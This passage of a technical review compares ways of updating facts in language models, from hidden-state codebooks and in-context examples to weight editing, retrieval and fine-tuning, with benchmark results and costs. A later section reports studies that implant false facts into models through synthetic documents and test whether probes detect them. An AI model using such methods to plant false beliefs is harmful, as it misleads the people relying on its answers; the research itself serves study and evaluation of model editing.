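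It is debatable whether SERAC corrects a model, since another model answers the corrected questions. For an operator who cares only about the answers customers receive, it does. But the original model still holds the old fact and will use it whenever the classifier misses a relevant question. The substitute may also be less capable than the original. In the question-answering tests it was T5-small, a much smaller model, and it would have to handle a complicated request that involved an edited fact. SERAC also retrieves only one edit per question, so it cannot combine two corrections in an answer.

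Because the memory could grow without limit, Mitchell and colleagues suggest periodically moving the corrections into the weights. They would train a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system, then empty the memory. They left this for future work. If this worked, the memory would hold corrections only between rounds of training.

### GRACE: replacing a hidden state

With GRACE, the original model still produces the answer, but a stored hidden state can replace the output of one layer. The codebook attached to that layer has entries with three parts:

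- The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model processed the edited question.
- The value is the hidden state that GRACE substitutes for the layer's output. GRACE finds it by gradient descent, adjusting it until the model gives the desired answer.
- The radius sets how close another question's hidden state must be to the key for GRACE to use the value.

For each new question, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the question falls within that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output and the later layers continue from there. Otherwise the model runs as usual.

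GRACE adjusts the radii as edits arrive. Suppose new entries start with a radius of 1 and the codebook contains one key. If a second edit's hidden state is more than 2 away from that key, GRACE gives it a separate entry. If it is 1.5 away and has the same answer, GRACE expands the existing radius to 2, which covers both questions. If it is 1.5 away and has a different answer, GRACE creates a second entry and sets both radii to 0.75 so they don't overlap.

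Hartvigsen and colleagues made 1,000 sequential zsRE edits to a T5 model with 60 million parameters. GRACE stored them in only 137 keys, because edits with the same answer can share one. The edited model's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 0.96 on the edited questions and 0.69 on its original task, down from 0.72 before editing. MEND scored 0.27 on the edited questions and 0.25 on the original task. Sharing saves few keys when every answer is different. GRACE needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 corrected sentences in GPT-2 XL.

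The score of 0.96 shows that GRACE retains its edits, but it is weaker evidence of how well they generalise. A larger starting radius covers more rephrasings but also affects more unrelated questions. The choice of layer also matters, because GRACE relies on similar questions having similar hidden states.

Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE does not update facts that follow from an edit. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same. GRACE also made the T5 model 1.32 times slower, although the delay did not increase as the codebook grew to about 4,500 entries. But an operator can inspect the codebook and undo an edit without affecting the original model.

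### IKE: worked examples in the prompt

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, put the correction in the prompt and add examples of how to use it. Their method, IKE (in-context knowledge editing), normally uses 32 examples. Each contains a new fact, a prompt and the right response. One set uses the false statement that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz:

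- A copy example repeats the statement, with "jazz" as the response.
- An update example words it differently, as "Sylvano Bussotti performs", again with "jazz" as the response.
- A retain example is about something else, such as what Fritz Kreisler plays, and keeps the original response, "violin".

IKE uses three update examples and four retain examples for every copy example, and it selects those most similar to the new fact.

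On GPT-J with CounterFact, IKE had an overall score of 89.6, compared with 91.5 for ROME and 63.3 for a prompt with only the new fact. The overall score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the edited statement, on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects. The model often applied the new fact too widely when the prompt contained nothing else, and accuracy on neighbouring subjects was 37.9 percent.

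The retain examples prevent much of this. When Zheng and colleagues removed them, accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 77.0 to 11.5 percent. Removing the update examples lowered accuracy on paraphrases from 95.2 to 73.8 percent, while removing the copy examples made little difference. The examples also have to be relevant, since choosing them at random reduced accuracy on neighbouring subjects to 45.0 percent.

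The paper also claims a 30-point gain over ROME in specificity, but this gain is in probability margins, not in the number of original answers preserved. On questions about neighbouring subjects, the original answer was on average 35.2 percentage points more probable than the new one with IKE, and 5.0 points more probable with ROME. The original answer was the more probable of the two slightly more often with ROME, in 78.5 percent of cases compared with 77.0 percent for IKE.

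IKE has a clearer advantage when a fact changes several times. Zheng and colleagues gave the model dated facts in order, such as an athlete's team in successive years, and then asked about the oldest one. With IKE, the right answer kept 88 percent of the probability it had after the first edit, because the earlier facts were still in the prompt, compared with 0.08 percent for ROME. This is a good reason to use the prompt when an operator wants to update a fact without losing its history.

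The method also worked on OPT-175B, where it scored 94.1 overall. But the prompt has limited space, and the examples make every question slower to process. Zheng and colleagues suggest storing a large set of edits in an external memory and retrieving only the relevant ones, which would again require a reliable way to judge relevance.

### Shorter prompts and better examples

Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, replace the worked examples with a few special tokens placed before and after the new fact. They train the numbers that represent these tokens until the model responds much as it would to the full IKE prompt. The training also keeps answers about neighbouring subjects close to the unedited model's.

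With Qwen2.5-7B, the method cut the average prompt from 959 tokens to 58 and made answering over five times faster. It also scored higher overall than IKE on CounterFact for all four models tested, for example 95.8 versus 94.0 on Llama 3 8B. Training took about 15.5 hours, and Youssef and colleagues calculate that the time saved makes up for this only after about 398,000 questions. Training also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a customer who can only send text cannot use the method.

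The tokens work less well when the prompt contains many edits. With 100 other edits in the prompt, Llama 3 8B still gave the new answer almost every time, but its accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 90.2 to 74.8 percent.

Other researchers keep the examples and use reinforcement learning to choose them. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced DR-IKE, which ranks the retain examples by usefulness and drops the less useful ones. But Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that DR-IKE's training rewarded only successful edits, which led it to discard the examples that protect other facts. On Llama-3.2-3B, DR-IKE raised the edit success rate from IKE's 78.0 percent to 85.0 percent but lowered accuracy on neighbouring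 subjects from 52.0 percent to 34.7 percent.

Their own method, MO-IKE, builds the prompt one example at a time, choosing from all three kinds and deciding when to stop. The reward for a finished prompt is

reward = E − λ₁P − λ₂N

E is 1 if the edit works and 0 if it doesn't. P is 1 if the model gets the paraphrase wrong, N is 1 if it gets the neighbouring fact wrong, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalties. In the same test, MO-IKE reached 92.0 percent on edits and 57.7 percent on neighbouring subjects. A version trained on Llama-3.2-3B also worked on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model without further training.

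Wang and colleagues note that accuracy on neighbouring facts is still only around 60 percent, which they attribute to the limits of in-context learning. Accuracy also depends on the underlying model, since plain IKE scored 84.4 percent on neighbouring subjects when Youssef and colleagues tested it with the larger Llama 3 8B. An operator can avoid some of these errors by adding a correction only to prompts that need it, but the software that selects those prompts can also make mistakes, as SERAC's classifier did.

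## What direct comparisons of the two approaches show

Ren and colleagues compared nine methods that change or add weights with two that store corrections outside the weights, using six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The edited models wrote their own answers, and a larger model checked them against the correct ones. This scoring is stricter than that in most earlier papers. The larger model's grades matched those of human graders on 96 percent of 250 sampled answers.

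The two outside methods were GRACE and Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), a simple form of retrieval that needs no training and first appeared in *Knowledge Updating?*. SCR searches a store of corrections for those most similar to the question, then uses the model to check whether they are relevant. If they pass this check, SCR adds them to the prompt. Otherwise the prompt contains only the question.

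Guoxiu He, Xin Song and Aixin Sun devised SCR and also co-wrote the comparison in which it did best. They call SCR a reference baseline rather than a competitor, but they still had an interest in the result.

### Damage from repeated edits

One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reasons step by step before it answers. After sequential editing on zsRE, its scores in percent were:

| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Portability |
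|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 38 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

In these tests, Ren and colleagues measured locality as the percentage of unrelated questions the model answered correctly. The unedited model scored only 15.5 percent, whereas it would score 100 percent under the usual definition of locality. Adding GRACE or SCR left the score at 15.5 percent, while AlphaEdit roughly halved it.

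Answers can change even when accuracy is equal. In a separate check after sequential editing, GRACE left all unrelated answers word for word the same, SCR left 46 percent the same, and AlphaEdit left 1.3 percent. This check counts even a harmless rewording as a change, but SCR sometimes lowered accuracy too. On another dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, it cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on unrelated questions from 29.7 to 11.6 percent. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell only from 30.2 to 28.4 percent.

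The weight editors deteriorated at very different rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, ROME's reliability fell from 80 percent after one edit to 43 percent after 20 and 2 percent after 50. MEMIT still scored 71 percent after 500 edits but zero after 1,000. AlphaEdit declined from 83 to 74 percent over 1,000 edits. MEMIT's success with 10,000 facts in 2022 is consistent with these results, because it wrote those facts together, while Ren and colleagues made their edits one at a time.

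Some of the damage extended beyond factual questions to mathematics. The unedited reasoning model averaged 53.5 percent on five sets of mathematics problems. After 100 edits, its average was zero with ROME and MEND, but 53.1 percent with AlphaEdit. On three broader tests, including graduate-level science questions, the model's average fell only from 54.2 to 52.9 percent with AlphaEdit.

The paper claims that weight editing consistently damages a model's core abilities, but these results support that claim only for ROME and MEND. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model could still reason but often got both the edited facts and unrelated facts wrong. AlphaEdit's performance also depended heavily on the model. In sequential editing of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B, it scored close to zero at every setting Ren and colleagues tried.

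After a single edit to Qwen3-14B, ROME was more reliable than SCR (68.5 percent versus 49.3 percent), although SCR had the higher average over all four tests. In sequential editing on the same model, SCR scored 85.4 percent and ROME scored close to zero.

Ren and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving the edited models the facts that SCR retrieved. After 100 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, SCR alone averaged 60.4 percent over the four tests, and AlphaEdit with SCR averaged 57.0 percent. ROME with SCR scored zero, because the edits had broken the model and it could no longer use a correct statement in its prompt.

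### Why small edits might cause large damage

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation based on how hidden states vary. If someone runs many texts through a model and records the hidden states at one layer, the states differ a lot along some directions and very little along others. An edit that shifts the hidden state slightly may be trivial along a direction with large variation but overwhelming along one with almost none. They measure this with the relative change:

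R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

Here n is the number of texts, and c_k is how far the edit moves the hidden state along direction k. The singular value σ_k measures the total variation along that direction, so σ_k / √n is the typical size of the model's own signal there.

Suppose there are 10,000 texts and two directions, with singular values of 500 and 1. The typical signal is 500 / 100 = 5 along the first direction and 1 / 100 = 0.01 along the second. An edit that moves the hidden state by 0.1 along both has a relative change of 0.1 / 5 = 0.02 in the first and 0.1 / 0.01 = 10 in the second. If 100 such edits all pushed the same way, both relative changes would be 100 times larger.

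The theory makes three assumptions:

- Some directions carry extremely weak signals, which Ren and colleagues call dimensional collapse. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they measured, the largest singular value was millions of times the smallest.
- Each edit is small enough for a simple linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The directions themselves stay roughly the same from one edit to the next.

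The last assumption soon fails in sequential editing, because the weak directions drift quickly. Ren and colleagues expect this to make the damage worse than the formula predicts. They describe the theory as "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a conclusive theory".

Their own measurements give it mixed support. For ROME and MEMIT, reliability tended to be lower when the relative change was larger (rank correlations of −0.86 and −0.96). AlphaEdit's correlation was −0.20, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

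In 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a single edit by ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit produced a relative change greater than 1. Yet one edit rarely ruins a model, and models edited with AlphaEdit still worked after hundreds. A large relative change therefore isn't enough to destroy a model's abilities, and Ren and colleagues treat it only as a sign of risk. Their theory suggests how local edits could have wide effects, but it doesn't yet predict which methods will break a model.

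### Whether a correction reaches its consequences

In-context editing already had an advantage on consequences in 2023, when a simple in-context baseline scored best on the new RippleEdits test.

In 2026, the gap was still wide on the full zsRE dataset with Llama 3.1 8B, where SCR scored 46.4 percent on portability and AlphaEdit 8.6 percent. GRACE scored 3.3 percent, slightly below the unedited model's 3.7. On this test, having the correction as text mattered more than keeping it out of the weights. GRACE's stored hidden state produces one particular answer, while SCR gives the model a sentence it can combine with other things it knows.

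Ren and colleagues found a similar gap with events, where one piece of news changes several facts, such as a man founding a company in Bergen and appointing its chief executive. After sequential edits to Llama 3.1 8B, SCR answered 53.0 percent of questions about the consequences correctly, compared with 14.2 percent for AlphaEdit and 7.1 percent for the unedited model. The comparison somewhat favours SCR because it received the original description of each event. The weight editors received subject-relation-object statements that GPT-4o had extracted, because their design requires that form.

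Even so, SCR got more than half of the zsRE portability questions wrong, and about two-thirds of those in Wiki-Counterfact. A retrieved correction supplies only the new fact, and the model still has to link it to other facts itself.

### Real changes over time

Most of these tests use invented facts, such as a false father for a mythological figure. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) instead uses more than 500,000 questions based on real changes to Wikidata. Retrieval performed far better than the specialised editing methods, though it took more computation per answer. Thomas Hartvigsen, who led the work on the editing method GRACE, co-wrote the paper, so the result doesn't come only from critics of editing.

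The retrieval system in *WikiBigEdit* stored each update as a question with its answer and searched by comparing new questions with the stored ones. Direct questions are therefore fairly easy, since the store already contains something close to them. The study also tested ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, and merged those weights into the model. This method took no more computation per answer than weight editing and consistently did better at scale.

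*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) tests whether models can keep track of facts that change repeatedly. The test uses dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, including changes of company leadership and sports transfers. Some questions concern one date, such as who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025. Others involve several dates, or facts about several people or organisations. Historical questions are about the time before 2024, which the models' original training covered.

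With Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages of exactly correct answers were:

| Method | Before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

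ROME and MEMIT left the model worse at answering questions about one date than it was with no update. LoRA fine-tuning did far better on those questions, which again suggests the weakness lies in the targeted editing methods rather than in weight changes generally. But LoRA hardly helped with questions about several dates, and it lowered accuracy on older facts.

Plain retrieval also did badly on the older facts, and not only with small models. GPT-4o answered 61.3 percent of the historical questions correctly on its own but only 9.9 percent with plain retrieval. The store contained only facts from 2024 and 2025, so a question about the richest person in March 2014 could retrieve names from ten years later. The weights still held the right answer, but the retrieved text kept the model from giving it. A version that let the model search repeatedly and reason between searches did better on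 questions with several sources but even worse on historical ones.

Chronos, which Liu, Cao and Li designed themselves, deals with this by using dates. It extracts the period that a question asks about and ranks each stored fact by

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ / τ)

Δ is the time between the fact and the period in question, τ controls how quickly older or newer facts lose relevance, and α sets the relative weight of topic and date. Chronos then prompts the model to recall relevant events from its training and puts them on a timeline with the retrieved facts. Without the recall step, GPT-4o's accuracy on historical questions fell from 64.0 to 6.3 percent.

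Retrieval is the better approach for recent facts, but only if the system can detect when a stored fact applies. SERAC's classifier and SCR's relevance check address this problem, though neither was built for questions about dates.

### Accepting a correction or repeating it

An edit can change the first answer a reasoning model produces without changing the reasoning that follows, so the model may go on to reject the new answer. In one example from Ren and colleagues, an edit changed the father of Eteocles to Dagobert. The edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then rejected that as wrong and answered "Clovis I".

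Slocum and colleagues tested this kind of failure more systematically. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, and others were absurd, such as an inverse cube law of gravity. They compared three methods:

- For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and they used the most effective one.
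- For targeted weight editing, they broke the background story into short statements and applied AlphaEdit to each.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The model was given tasks that depended indirectly on a fact, to test whether it would use the fact. For example, a model with the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven. Models usually used the fact in such tasks after prompting or document fine-tuning, but not after AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit was designed for short factual statements, so the complicated stories may partly explain its poor result. Generating more versions of each statement did not consistently improve the result.

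Prompted models did much worse than fine-tuned ones when the new fact was challenged. In one test, the model was told that it had learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the fact, while fine-tuned models usually defended it unless it was absurd. Letting a fine-tuned reasoning model think for longer made almost no difference.

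This matters to an operator whose customers may dispute a correction. But the facts in the experiment were false, so a model that abandoned them was moving back towards the truth. It might be less likely to abandon a true correction.

The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes mostly classified both prompted and fine-tuned facts as true. A stricter probe, also trained on implanted facts, still identified most of the false ones, missing only the most plausible facts from document fine-tuning. Changing the weights can therefore implant a fact more deeply than a prompt does, but this result came from extensive training on one fact, not a targeted edit.

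Sutradhar and Roger provide more recent evidence that models can ignore the text they receive. They put false facts inside a marked section of Qwen3-8B's prompt. In a test with 80 facts, the model acted on the supplied fact in only 30 percent of its answers, and in 8 percent it did so without mentioning the source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed the prompt far more often in Jeripity Venkata's study, but those models are much larger. Many of the facts given to Qwen3-8B, such as that light travels more slowly than sound, also contradicted basic knowledge.

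Sutradhar and Roger then combined the two approaches. They fine-tuned the model once on documents about many facts, each with its fact in the marked section, to teach it to treat whatever appeared there as true. On simple questions about facts it had not been trained on, the share of answers that used the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9 percent to 65 percent after training on 100 facts, and to 86 percent after 10,000. When challenged repeatedly, the model still abandoned the fact more often than models fine-tuned on a single fact.

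The combined method had one advantage over fine-tuning on each fact separately. Models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real people, places and substances from invented ones, while the model with the general training kept most of that ability. All the models did about as well as the original on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so deep acceptance of one false fact can have side effects that those tests don't reveal.

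### The cost of each approach

In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds to make one edit to Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, 1,000 separate edits would take almost four hours. Adding a fact to SCR's store took practically no time, but SCR took about twice as long as the edited model to answer each question. This ratio rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 when the store grew from 100 facts to 1,000.

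Document fine-tuning costs far more to set up. Slocum and colleagues estimate that generating the 40,000 documents for one fact cost about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with the cheaper GPT-4.1 Nano, before any training. The fine-tuned model then needs no search or extra text in its prompt. On cost alone, changing the weights makes most sense for a few lasting corrections to a model that answers many questions. If facts change often, an outside store is the better choice.
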